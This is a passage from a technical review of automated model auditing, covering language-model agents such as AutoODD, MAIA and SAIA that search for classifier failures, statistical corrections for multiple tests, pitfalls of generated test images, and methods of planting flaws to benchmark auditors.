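The searches in the previous section follow a rule fixed before the first test. An agent instead uses a language model to choose a test, run it through a software tool, read the result and decide what to test next. If a classifier misreads a cyan 7, the agent can reason that the colour or the digit may be at fault, and try a cyan 3. A tester who reasoned like this needed about 19 tests to find a failing row of ten cells, while random testing needed about 92. The hope is that an agent can reduce the number of tests as much without being told which patterns to expect.

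### How AutoODD works

Martin and colleagues built AutoODD for testers who can send inputs to a model but know nothing about its training data or structure. ODD stands for "operational design domain", the conditions under which a system works reliably. A person first lists the attributes and their values. The program then repeats five steps:

1. The language model picks one value for each attribute, such as cyan and 7.
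2. In a small share of the steps, ε, the program discards this choice and substitutes one based on surrogate models.
3. A converter turns the combination into an image, the classifier answers, and the program records a pass or a failure.
4. A text encoder turns the attribute words into lists of numbers, and the program refits one Gaussian process per attribute to the results so far. Each process predicts failures from the value of its own attribute alone.
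5. The language model reads the result and either picks another test or stops and summarises the weak conditions in words.

Because the surrogates work on encoded words, a result for one value also changes the prediction for similar words. If the encoder places purple near pink, a failure on a purple digit raises the predicted failure rate of pink digits.

For the digits, the agent had one tool that tests a digit-colour pair and another that ends the audit. Its instructions forbid it to test a pair twice or to report a pattern it has not confirmed pair by pair. The agent must therefore test all ten cyan digits before it can report that the network fails on cyan. This is a sensible safeguard, but each result rests on a single tinted image. If the network reads 60 per cent of cyan 7s correctly, there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent will record a pass and never test that pair again.

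Martin and colleagues describe the substitution in step 2 inconsistently. In the printed algorithm, the program picks the combination with the highest predicted failure rate, weighted by how likely that combination is to occur in use. When they discuss the results, they say that it picks the most uncertain combination. Suppose cyan 3s and brown 4s are equally common, and the surrogates predict with high confidence that cyan 3s fail but are very uncertain about brown 4s. The first rule picks cyan 3s and the second picks brown 4s. They also credit the substitution with following up known failures in one place and with exploring new combinations in another, so it is unclear which rule produced their results.

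### Two surrogates and two failing cells

Surrogates fitted separately to each attribute cannot learn that a failure depends on a combination of attributes. Suppose the classifier fails only on cyan 7s, and the agent has tested the other 99 combinations of digit and colour. All the other 7s and all the other cyan digits passed, so both surrogates predict that cyan 7s are safe. If the agent has tested cyan 7s as well, one of the ten results for 7s is a failure, as is one of the ten for cyan. The two surrogates together then predict a slight weakness on all 7s and all cyan digits.

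With a second failing cell, the surrogates may not even rank the cells correctly after a full test. Suppose brown 4s fail too.

| | Brown | Cyan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fails | passes |
| 7 | passes | fails |

The 4s, the 7s, the brown digits and the cyan digits each have one failure in ten. If the surrogates reproduce these rates, any rule that combines a digit's rate with a colour's rate gives the same prediction for all four combinations of these digits and colours, although two of them pass.

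Unequal rates would not solve the problem. Suppose a higher risk on either attribute raises the prediction. If the surrogates rate 7s as riskier than 4s and cyan as riskier than brown, cyan 4s, which pass, will rank above brown 4s, which fail. If they rate brown as the riskier colour instead, brown 7s, which pass, will rank highest. No such pair of surrogates can rank both failing cells above both passing ones. The Lasso that Le Coz and colleagues used as a surrogate has the same limit.

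This matters most for patterns that link two attributes. Suppose a classifier fails whenever the digit and the background have the same colour, for lack of contrast. With ten colours for each, every digit or background colour fails in exactly one of its ten pairings, so separate surrogates predict the same failure rate for every combination. A single surrogate fitted to both attributes could represent these failures. A person would probably notice the rule after two or three failures, and the language model might too, since it has the full record of tests. The limit applies only to the tests that the surrogates choose.

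### Rows, columns and scattered pairs

The first of Martin and colleagues' four hypotheses is that AutoODD does best when the failures form a pattern. They tested this on the three networks described earlier, trained without 7s, without cyan or without ten randomly chosen digit–colour pairs. AutoODD found failures fastest when cyan was missing, then when the 7s were missing, and did much worse on the ten random pairs. They attribute the difference between cyan and the 7s to the encoder, which placed the names of the digits closer together than the names of the colours.

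The poor result on scattered pairs is expected, given the earlier argument about random arrangements. Of the three conditions, only scattered pairs test for compositional failures, because the other two remove a value entirely.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because Martin and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy on the ten removed pairs, and it may classify many of them correctly. A low discovery rate could therefore mean that the agent searched badly or that it had few failures to find. They could have settled this by running the network on 20 images of each cell before the audit (2,000 runs of a very small network) and scoring the agent only on the cells where the network fails.

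The comparison for the other two conditions is also weak. Martin and colleagues plot their results against the expected performance of random search and include no other search method from outside their framework. A short program could follow the 19-test procedure from the previous section, and comparing it with the agent would show whether the language model contributed anything on this grid. The agent had the same hint as the program, since its published instructions mention that a full row or column may fail, with "all 6s" and "all purples" as examples.

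Martin and colleagues' second hypothesis is that AutoODD is guaranteed to cover the whole grid when ε is above zero and concentrates on known failures when ε is zero. They compared ε = 0 with ε = 0.1. Audits at ε = 0, which had no substitutions, finished much sooner but could miss failures outside the pattern the agent was following. The guarantee is doubtful because the agent decides when to stop, and an audit of 30 tests at ε = 0.1 includes about three substitutions, which can't cover the remaining cells of a 100-cell grid. If the program also substitutes the combination most likely to fail, these three tests will tend to fall near failures already found.

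### A detector for approaching aircraft

The evidence for the remaining hypotheses comes mainly from tests on AirTrack, a real system that detects and tracks other aircraft in pairs of greyscale video frames. Martin and colleagues planted no failures in it. They used GPT-4o to create background images for chosen conditions and moved aircraft across them along paths taken from real video. The five attributes were time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather.

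They report two findings here:

- The surrogates become more useful as the grid grows. On the 100 digit cells, it made little difference whether the substituted tests came from the surrogates or were random. On the 1,440 aircraft cells, the surrogates found failures faster.
- Surrogates help more when the program uses them to overrule the language model than when the language model consults them. Martin and colleagues removed the substitutions and gave the agent a tool that returned the surrogates' estimate for any combination. This version did much worse than the versions with substituted tests, including the one with random substitutions. They blame erratic choices and repeated tests.

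In the second finding, an agent with a full view of the surrogates did worse than one whose choices a program sometimes replaced at random, which fits poorly with the idea that agents search well because they reason well. A program can also easily prevent the repeats by rejecting any combination already on its list.

Without a full test of the 1,440 cells, nobody knows how many failures the agent missed. The grid also includes weather that hardly ever occurs. Clear skies with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm, together with snow in summer, make up 270 cells, nearly a fifth of the total. The weight for how likely a combination is in use could push these cells down the list, but Martin and colleagues don't explain how they set it.

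In a published extract from the audit, the agent notes that the detector does badly in heavy rain and fog. It then picks the value with the most failures for each attribute (twilight, overcast, an industrial area, summer, heavy rain) and tests them together, and the detector fails. This finds failures well, but it is a poor way to find compositional ones, where the combination is worse than its parts predict. Five values that each cause failures will probably cause more together, so the result doesn't show whether this failure is compositional. To find out, the agent would have had to change one value at a time, as Metzen and colleagues did with the orange minivan.

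### Agents that invent their own attributes

AutoODD needs a person to list the attributes, and Martin and colleagues name a search without a fixed list as future work. An older agent, MAIA, already worked without one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how MAIA gives GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, tools for experiments on image models. The agent writes short Python programs that combine these tools. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that score highest on some part of a network, generate new pictures from a description, and edit existing ones, for instance by changing a background.

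Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to improve a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of dog breed and background. They took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise four breeds in artificial images, where each breed appeared with a particular type of background, and tested it on images that changed the pairing. Its accuracy was 73.1 per cent. They then gave MAIA 50 units from the network's final layer of features (a unit outputs one number per image) and asked which ones responded to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA chose 22. A simple classifier trained on the same unbalanced images, using only those units, reached 83.7 per cent. A standard statistical method that also chose 22 units from the unbalanced data reached 75.7 per cent, and 86.5 per cent when it had balanced data.

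MAIA had no balanced data, but it could generate images of any breed on any background to test combinations that the training images lacked. This probably explains part of its advantage over the statistical method. The experiment doesn't produce a list of failing combinations, though, and Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs supervision because it tends to confirm its own hypotheses and to draw conclusions from a few images. MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, runs it for up to 25 rounds to name the visual concepts in a network.

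### SAIA checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to this procedure. Its agent, SAIA, receives an image model and a target, such as "teddy bear", and has to find which other features of a picture raise or lower the model's score for that target. SAIA's tools are much like MAIA's.

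An audit has two stages. In the first, SAIA lists hypotheses, generates or edits images to test them, reads the audited model's scores and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion. In the second, a separate language model uses that conclusion to write 20 image descriptions, ten that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the audited model scores the images. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives all the images and scores and returns to the first stage.

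In one audit, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA turned to that explanation. Most audits ended after two to four of the ten allowed rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes of computing.

To test the agent against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each depend on one attribute, covering 18 types of dependence. They made each model by joining an object detector to a second model that checks for the attribute, rather than by training it. For example, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives its normal score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird elsewhere. A number α sets the strength of the dependence. Li and colleagues describe α in two ways that don't quite agree, but their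 results make sense if the model multiplies the score by 1 − α when the attribute is missing. A score of 0.80 then falls to 0.08 at α = 0.9 and to 0.40 at α = 0.5.

SAIA was compared with three alternatives. The first described the highest-scoring images in a single pass, without experiments. The second was an agent like MAIA that had the same tools and language model as SAIA but lacked SAIA's check. The third ran ten such agents and kept the description that best predicted the model's scores, which tests whether SAIA's advantage comes only from making more attempts.

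The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 new images for which the description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended above all three alternatives at both strengths, though Li and colleagues report these averages only as curves. They also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions came closer to the true dependence. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's over each alternative in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, a modest improvement on the 50 per cent that would mean no difference.

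Li and colleagues also disrupted the image generator. When they replaced half of SAIA's descriptions with blank ones, SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials and changed its approach or ignored the images. In a subtler test, they made the generator draw men more or less often while SAIA examined a detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by men. SAIA found the dependence every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, because the effect of the wearer's gender is hard to see when nearly all the test pictures show men.

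SAIA also found dependences in two widely used models. CLIP's score for "teacher" was higher in classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, scored pedestrians higher at crosswalks. Li and colleagues then collected real photographs with and without each feature:

| Model and target | Generated images, with / without the feature | Real photographs, with / without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
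| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Li and colleagues call this strong support for the dependences. The differences are all in the same direction, but for wine glasses the difference is only 0.01 on real photographs. For YOLOv8 the differences are larger on photographs than on generated images, which may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of photographs. A detector that scores a pedestrian at 0.33 instead of 0.54 may also still report the pedestrian, depending on its threshold, so SAIA's findings need a second test before they count as systematic failures.

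### Wooden benches and beaches

Each of the 130 models depends on a single attribute, so they can't show whether an agent finds failures that involve two. To test this, Li and colleagues built ten more models from five pairs of attributes. For each pair, one model gives a full score only if both attributes are present ("and"), and the other gives a full score if at least one is present ("or"). The table shows the two bench detectors, where "metal" stands for any material other than wood.

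| | Wooden, on a beach | Wooden, elsewhere | Metal, on a beach | Metal, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" detector | full score | low | low | low |
| "Or" detector | full score | full score | full score | low |

The "or" detector has the pattern of a compositional failure. It handles metal benches on beaches and wooden benches away from beaches, and scores low only on metal benches away from beaches. The "and" detector scores low on all metal benches and on all benches away from beaches, so a single attribute value is enough to predict a low score.

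SAIA found both attributes in four of the five "and" models and one of the five "or" models. The agent without the self-check did not find both attributes in any of the ten.

| Models | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | Without self-check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "And" | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| "Or" | Without self-check | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "Or" | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

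Li and colleagues report these results as percentages, 80 and 20 for SAIA, which makes them look more certain than they are. With four successes in five, the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to more than 99 per cent, and with one in five, anywhere from less than 1 to 72 per cent. If the two agents were equally good, a split as uneven as four against none would still occur about one time in 20. On the "or" models, the agents differ by a single case.

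"Or" models are nevertheless likely to be harder for SAIA, because its check accepts a half-right answer. Suppose SAIA concludes that the detector prefers wooden benches, and the check generates ten wooden benches and ten metal ones, with one of each on a beach. The detector scores each image either 0.80 or 0.08. For the "and" detector, the wooden benches average 0.152 and the metal ones 0.08. These averages are close, so SAIA keeps looking and may find the beach. For the "or" detector, the wooden benches average 0.80 and the metal ones 0.152, so the conclusion passes the check even though it omits the beach. The omission also barely lowers the predictiveness score, because "prefers wooden benches" predicts 19 of the 20 images correctly.

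Li and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that the search ends once SAIA has found one attribute. That can't be the whole explanation, since SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five "or" models. SAIA may also have been misled by the highest-scoring images. For an "and" detector, these all show wooden benches on beaches, so both attributes stand out. For an "or" detector, they may be a mixture of wooden park benches and beach benches of all kinds, so neither attribute appears in all of them. SAIA reported that the "or" detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues propose that future agents follow a tree of experiments that forces them to look for a second dependence. A simpler addition would be to test all four combinations of presence and absence whenever the agent has named two candidate attributes, which would distinguish "and"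 from "or".

These results also come from older language models. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and a newer model might propose better hypotheses or notice that one metal bench scored high. At Li and colleagues' prices, auditing all ten models 20 times each would cost at most $600 plus computing, and would show much more than one run per model.

### What the language model contributes

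The argument for agents is that many failures have causes people can put into words, such as a missing colour or a background that goes with one class. Language models contain a lot of information about which things go together, so an agent can guess such a cause from a few results and design a test that separates it from a rival explanation. The agent doesn't need a list of attributes, and it reports its findings in a form that a developer can act on. These claims are plausible, and SAIA's improvement over its rounds supports the claim that reading results and revising hypotheses helps.

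The experiments don't show that an agent beats a good search program. Martin and colleagues compared AutoODD with random search and with reduced versions of itself. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with agents of the same kind and with a one-pass description. Neither group compared its agent with a program that tests each attribute on a list and then each pair. SAIA could also have been compared with HiBug2 and LADDER, which use language models to propose attributes and leave the search to a fixed procedure. If they did as well as SAIA with the same number of images, it would mean that proposing attributes is useful but choosing tests one by one adds little.

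Recent audits of models that make predictions from patient data have compared language models with scripts. *Computation, not weight access* found that a language model with a calculator and permission to query the networks could plan and carry out an audit by itself, but that a few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) found that a language model and a purpose-written script each caught nearly all the planted flaws. A script should be hard to beat on a fixed grid of digits and colours, because someone has already decided what to look for. Agents have more to offer on photographs, where nobody may have listed the relevant attribute.

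The knowledge that helps an agent guess a cause can also mislead it. Thirty of SAIA's benchmark models reverse a familiar association, for example by scoring glasses higher on young people than on old ones. SAIA's descriptions of these models were less predictive than those of models with the usual association, although they improved with further rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior beliefs narrow the hypotheses it considers. Their instructions probably add to this by listing the kinds of bias to look for and giving white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples. An agent that tests plausible causes first will find an unexpected failure, such as one on cyan 7s, late or not at all.

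Another approach is to train the agent on the errors of the model it is testing. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about photographs. One model writes questions, the tested model answers them, and a third judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The questioner earns a reward only for a valid question that the tested model gets wrong, and the reward is smaller if the question resembles earlier ones the tested model got wrong. This reward pushes the questioner towards different failures, whereas AutoODD's agent follows up a failure it has found.

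Jain and colleagues accept only questions that are "standalone and non-compositional", which may make the method less suited to finding compositional failures. A single question can still call on several skills, but the rule may exclude questions that explicitly ask about two attributes together. Their count of errors is also uncertain, because they used Gemini 3 Flash to decide which answers were wrong in the evaluation, and it agreed with human judges on only 75 per cent of the 1,200 answers they checked.

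An easier safeguard is to choose some of the tests at random from a list that the agent did not write. Random tests don't depend on what the language model rates as plausible, so they can reach a cell like cyan 7s, where a failure has no obvious explanation. They can also serve as the random sample for estimating the failure rate. The version of AutoODD with random substitutions came close to this design, and it did better on the aircraft detector than the agent that consulted the surrogates itself.

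## Checking whether a reported failure is real

A search that tries many combinations can report some as weak by chance alone. Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent accurate on every one of 1,440 combinations, the size of the aircraft grid, and a tester tries each on ten images. Each combination has a 1.15 per cent chance of three or more errors, so about 17 of the 1,440 will show an accuracy of 70 per cent or less, although none is weak.

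The tester can run those 17 again on ten new images each. Each combination still has a 1.15 per cent chance of three or more errors, so the expected number that fail twice is 0.2, and usually none does. A combination on which accuracy really is 70 per cent has a 62 per cent chance of three or more errors in every retest. If the tester used a single image per combination, as Martin and colleagues did with their digits, the same sound classifier would fail on about 72 of the 1,440 combinations.

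### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate on each of 1,440 cells, and a search tests it on ten examples from each, then about three times out of four the worst-looking cell will have at least four errors. Anyone who quotes the search's own figure will then report an accuracy of 60 per cent or lower for that cell, because the search selected it for errors that occurred by chance.

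Selection also exaggerates the error rates of cells that really are weak, though by less. Suppose 40 of the 1,440 cells have a true error rate of 30 per cent and the rest 5 per cent, and the tester keeps every cell with three or more errors. That gives about 25 weak cells and 16 sound ones. The 25 weak cells average 39 per cent errors in this batch, above their true rate of 30, because weak cells that happened to have fewer than three errors were excluded. The error rate in the report should therefore come from the retest.

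In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) checked whether 34 yes/no properties of questions about long documents were linked to the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. On the questions used for the search, error was 36 percentage points lower when the text was dense with names and similar phrases, but on the questions held back for checking, the difference was 5 points. For one property chosen in advance, a gap of 36 points would arise by chance in 0.8 per cent of cases. With 34 properties, the expected number of gaps that large by chance is 0.28.

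### Corrections for many tests

A p-value is the chance that a classifier with no weakness on a cell would do at least as badly there as it did. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1,440 cells the limit becomes 0.000035. Five errors in ten images have a p-value of 0.000064, so a cell needs six errors to count as a failure. This excludes nearly all the cells that did badly by chance, but a cell with a true accuracy of 70 per cent reaches six errors in only 5 per cent of batches of ten.

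The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over repeated audits, to a chosen level q. The tester sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r / L, and reports the first r findings. For example, an audit of ten cells with q = 0.10 might give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.045, with the other six above 0.2. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure reports three cells. Bonferroni with the same 0.10 would report one.

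Overlapping slices complicate this because their tests are dependent. The result for cyan digits, for example, includes the result for cyan 7s. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding unusual subgroups in tabular data, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows for any dependence between tests but sets stricter limits. Chung and colleagues prefer alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of an allowance for error and each discovery adds to it. This suits a search that tests its most promising slices early, since those discoveries increase the allowance for later tests.

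Testing in two stages usually helps more than a more sophisticated correction for multiple tests. Suppose one cell in the grid of 1,440 has a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the tester retests every cell with at least three errors in its first ten images. If the weak cell is among them, the tester will have about 18 cells to retest, and running 100 new images on each adds 1,800 to the original 14,400. With a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests, a cell needs at least 13 errors in 100 to count as a real failure. The weak cell will almost always reach that threshold, and the chance that any sound cell does is about 2.5 per cent. The remaining risk is a 38 per cent chance that the weak cell has two errors or fewer in the first batch and is never retested. Retesting every cell with at least two errors would cut that risk to 15 per cent, but about 124 sound cells would be retested too.

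*SubROC* also splits the data, searching for subgroups in one part and testing them on the other. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class mix, so that the effects of size or class mix are not mistaken for a weakness. The split works only if the second part is not used in the search. If an agent reads the retest results, revises its hypothesis and tests again on the same images, those images have become search data.

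Repantis and colleagues developed a screen that uses decoys. They shuffle a property's yes/no labels among the questions, so any remaining gap in error is due to chance, and use many such gaps to set the threshold for the real properties. Properties that pass must then show a gap of at least ten points in the same direction on held-back questions. In their main audits, this method confirmed exactly the same patterns as Benjamini–Hochberg with the same final check. But when the errors were shuffled at random, leaving no real patterns to find, the decoy screen still confirmed a pattern in up to 8.5 per cent of audits, against at most 1.6 per cent for Benjamini–Hochberg.

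Their simulations also show that a small audit can confirm little. With 160 questions, half of them held back, a real gap of 15 points passed both steps in 8.7 per cent of trials. The rate reached 80 per cent only when the gap was about 37 points. On two public benchmarks the procedure confirmed nothing, although SliceLine, a slice search program, returned groups with error rates as high as 93 per cent, some of which may be real failures.

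Confirming that a combination is weak does not settle whether the combination itself is to blame or only its separate attributes. In one audit, the model had to find a code in linked tables. Its error rate was 65 per cent on questions that needed three lookups, against 7.5 per cent on those that needed one. On three-lookup questions that also named the project indirectly, it was 72.5 per cent. Both patterns passed every test. The published rates imply an error rate of 57.5 per cent on three-lookup questions with direct wording, so indirect wording added 15 points. The 80 one-lookup questions produced only six errors. If all six were on indirectly worded questions, indirect wording added 15 points there too, and the combination's error rate was exactly what the separate effects predict. If the errors were split evenly between the two wordings, indirect wording added nothing there, and the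 combination's error rate was 15 points higher than predicted. Repantis and colleagues warn against reading their confirmed combinations as interactions.

### Putting a slice into words

A tester can retest a reported failure on cyan 7s because the description identifies which images to collect. Domino and similar methods return a group of images, and someone has to describe what they share before anyone can collect more. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this.

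Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, another clustering method, each returned four slices per object. As a baseline, the researchers drew random images that the network had got wrong. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these sets, 20 images at a time, and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. For one slice, all three students who saw it thought the network did badly on broccoli on pizza.

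Johnson and colleagues then searched for images that fitted each description, whether or not the network had recognised the object in them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on up to 40 such images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had at least 15 matching images, and 70 of those (51 per cent) were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for Domino's slices, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot's and 35 per cent for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

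Students found the computed slices easier to describe than the random errors, and more of the images fitted their descriptions, but this did not make the descriptions more accurate. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60 per cent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all the slices from the two methods. As in the earlier example of zebras and people, a description that fits the errors can also fit many images that the network gets right. Students also disagreed about what a slice showed, with all three giving equivalent descriptions for a quarter of the slices and three different ones for 30 per cent.

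Accuracy measured on 15 images has a standard error of up to 13 points, so some of the experiment's verdicts could have been different with other images. The 44 excluded descriptions are a more serious gap for anyone interested in combinations, because too few photographs matched them and they therefore probably include the rarest groups.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that gathers all the examples fitting a description, so a tester can check a hypothesis on the whole group, not just the errors. Chen and colleagues cite the disagreement between people as one reason the field still has no standard way to score slice discovery. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its slices by homogeneity, which is high when most members of a returned slice come from the same known weak slice. The paper acknowledges that this measure can favour many small slices over a few large ones. A slice of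 one image, for example, is perfectly homogeneous but useless as a description.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counter-evidence, meaning images that fit the description of a reported failure but that the classifier gets right. For example, a developer who believes that the classifier fails on broccoli on pizza learns most from photographs of broccoli on pizza that it classifies correctly.

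### Images that do not show what the tester asked for

A tester can generate as many new images of a combination as the budget allows, but this only removes errors due to chance. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined images generated from short descriptions containing ImageNet class names. The generator drew a band called Turnstile for "turnstile", and people for "redbone", a breed of hound. A classifier that doesn't label the band "turnstile" is right, but the test counts this as an error, and a second batch of images repeats the false error.

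Metzen and colleagues distinguish images that lack the class from images that show the class but lack the requested attributes. Images that lack the class create false failures, while those with the wrong attributes more often hide real ones because they are easier to classify, as when the generator draws a white minivan instead of an orange one. For 100 descriptions of cars, they used CLIP, which makes mistakes of its own, to estimate that about 89 per cent of images matched overall and at least 85 per cent matched for each description.

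They used several controls, and some of them work only up to a point:

- They gave the word for the class 1.5 times its normal weight in the description, which made the object appear more reliably. Higher weights spoiled the pictures.
- They compared versions of the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much better at revealing planted failures than two later versions, which they attribute to its following descriptions more faithfully. Picture quality mattered less.
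- They scored a combination by the median of 16 images, which limits the effect of badly drawn ones but can also bury a real failure. A classifier that is confidently wrong on six images and right on ten has almost the same median as one that is right on all 16.
- They checked the orange minivans with a second classifier and with real photographs, as described earlier.

If most images of a combination lack the class, the median is misleading too, and Metzen and colleagues see no reliable way to notice this without a person. Careful prompting can make such cases rarer. *DiffuSyn Bench* (2024), which generates test images with deliberate mistakes such as objects from the wrong era, reports failed generations in 28.1 per cent of images when a single language model wrote the descriptions, and in 5.8 per cent when several language models divided the writing and checking.

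Even a correct generated image can differ from a photograph. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on images from 13 generators. A network trained on images from Qwen, a recent generator, scored 97.9 per cent on new Qwen images but 9.9 per cent on real photographs. A network trained on real photographs scored 73.0 per cent on them. The generated classes are apparently much easier to tell apart than real ones. This experiment concerned training, but it suggests that tests on generated images may overstate a classifier's accuracy. The orange minivan results are consistent with this, since ConvNeXt-B misclassified a far larger share of the photographs than of the generated images.

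### How many bad images a filter may let through

Many testers use a second model as a validator to discard generated images that do not match the request. Suppose 28 per cent of the images of some combination are wrong, and the validator discards nine in ten of the wrong images and one in ten of the good ones. About 4 per cent of the accepted images are still wrong. This rarely matters in a test with a margin of ten points, but it can matter a good deal once a developer trains on the images to repair the failure.

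*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measures how faulty training copies affect accuracy. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes so that the background matched the class 95 per cent of the time, and added a watermark that matched it 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary network reached 66.5 per cent accuracy on its worst group, and training on copies with swapped backgrounds raised this to 93.4 per cent. When 5 per cent of the accepted copies were faulty, showing a bird of the other class under the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 per cent, below that of the ordinary network.

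The faulty copies make the network rely less on the bird and more on the watermark, which nobody has dealt with. In Alavi's simplified model, if the bird always matches its true label, the tolerance for faulty copies is one minus the watermark's reliability, or 10 per cent. The real curve broke below that level. When he accounted for the smaller class making up only 21 per cent of the images, the tolerance dropped to 3 per cent. This fits the result, but he derived it after the first prediction failed. If the training copies vary both the background and the watermark, the tolerance is 21 per cent.

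He recommends auditing a sample of accepted edits, and this worked in his experiment. All 50 audited copies from the edit that swaps birds were faulty, so that edit was dropped. Without the audit, the worst group lost almost 13 points. For the edits that passed, 50 checks without a fault put the upper limit on the share of faulty copies at 5.8 per cent. Getting below the 3 per cent tolerance for a network with one shortcut still in place would take 99 checks without a fault.

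Alavi made those edits by exact compositing. When he used an image editor and had a vision-language model check the results, at most 0.3 per cent of the edits damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. Testing a classifier on such edits would therefore miss most of a failure. A classifier that errs on 80 per cent of birds on the wrong background, and never otherwise, would have a measured error rate of only 11 to 34 per cent on the edited images.

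An agent that edits an image and watches the score can confirm shortcuts that aren't real. In the same work, Alavi's program proposed shortcuts and tested each by comparing the effect of an edit with the effect of harmless changes such as cropping. It also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, because any large edit moves the score. When Alavi used such placebos as the comparison, the program confirmed none of them.

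### Three ways to plant a flaw

Nobody knows every failure of a real classifier, so an audit cannot show how many it missed. Researchers therefore introduce a failure on purpose and check whether the search finds it. They withhold training data, alter the score of a finished model, or add a term to its log-odds.

| Planting method | What it makes certain | What it makes artificial |
|---|---|---|
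| Withhold data | The combination was missing from training | Little in the model itself; it learned from incomplete data, as real models do |
| Alter a finished model's score | The score drops wherever a detector finds the attribute present or absent | A rule outside the network decides, and the drop is the same everywhere |
| Add a term to the log-odds | Which inputs the flaw affects, and by exactly how much | A sharp edge and a uniform shift, unconnected with anything in the data |

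Martin and colleagues withheld digits and colours from the training data. A classifier may still succeed on a combination it never saw in training, so this approach needs a matched control. Metzen and colleagues object that training a new model for every flaw takes a lot of computation and does not always produce the intended error. The classifier may also have failures that nobody planted, as in Domino's tests.

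Li and colleagues made test models for SAIA by altering scores based on a component that checks for an attribute. If that component mistakes a lake shore for a beach, the model's true dependence differs from the label that the agent has to match. In a test with cars and trucks, Metzen and colleagues used a simple method to plant a flaw in a combination of three attributes. They had CLIP compare each image with "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". They also compared it with phrases for a red car, a car in a forest and a van, and counted the lowest of these three similarities towards "truck". Only an image that matches all three phrases, such as one of a red van in a forest, is pushed strongly towards the wrong answer. The classifier stays mostly accurate on cars with only one or two of the attributes, as in a compositional failure.

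### A blind audit of 32 stroke models

Adding a term to the log-odds is the method of *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a study from November 2026. Its models predict, from 25 facts recorded when a stroke patient entered a trial, whether the patient will be dead within six months, or dead or dependent on others at six months. The researchers trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of readable curves), boosted decision trees and a neural network for each outcome. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies:

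- The first copy predicts too low a risk for patients who meet two or three conditions at once, such as being female and having visual field loss. It subtracts 1.0 from their log-odds, which turns a 21.5 per cent risk of death into 9 per cent.
- The second reverses the effect of a known risk factor.
- The third adds a sudden step of 1.0, up or down, above some age, blood pressure or delay.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which had flaws. It could write code to get a model's log-odds for any patients it invented, and it made a median of 12 such calls. The instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they asked for problems of exactly these three types. A program judged the answers by rules fixed beforehand. For comparison, the researchers wrote a script that searched for the same types using only queries.

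| Type of flaw | Runs that found the planted flaw | Script, models | Checkable reports | Passed the check | Failed, but partly there | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup (two or three conditions) | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| Reversed factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
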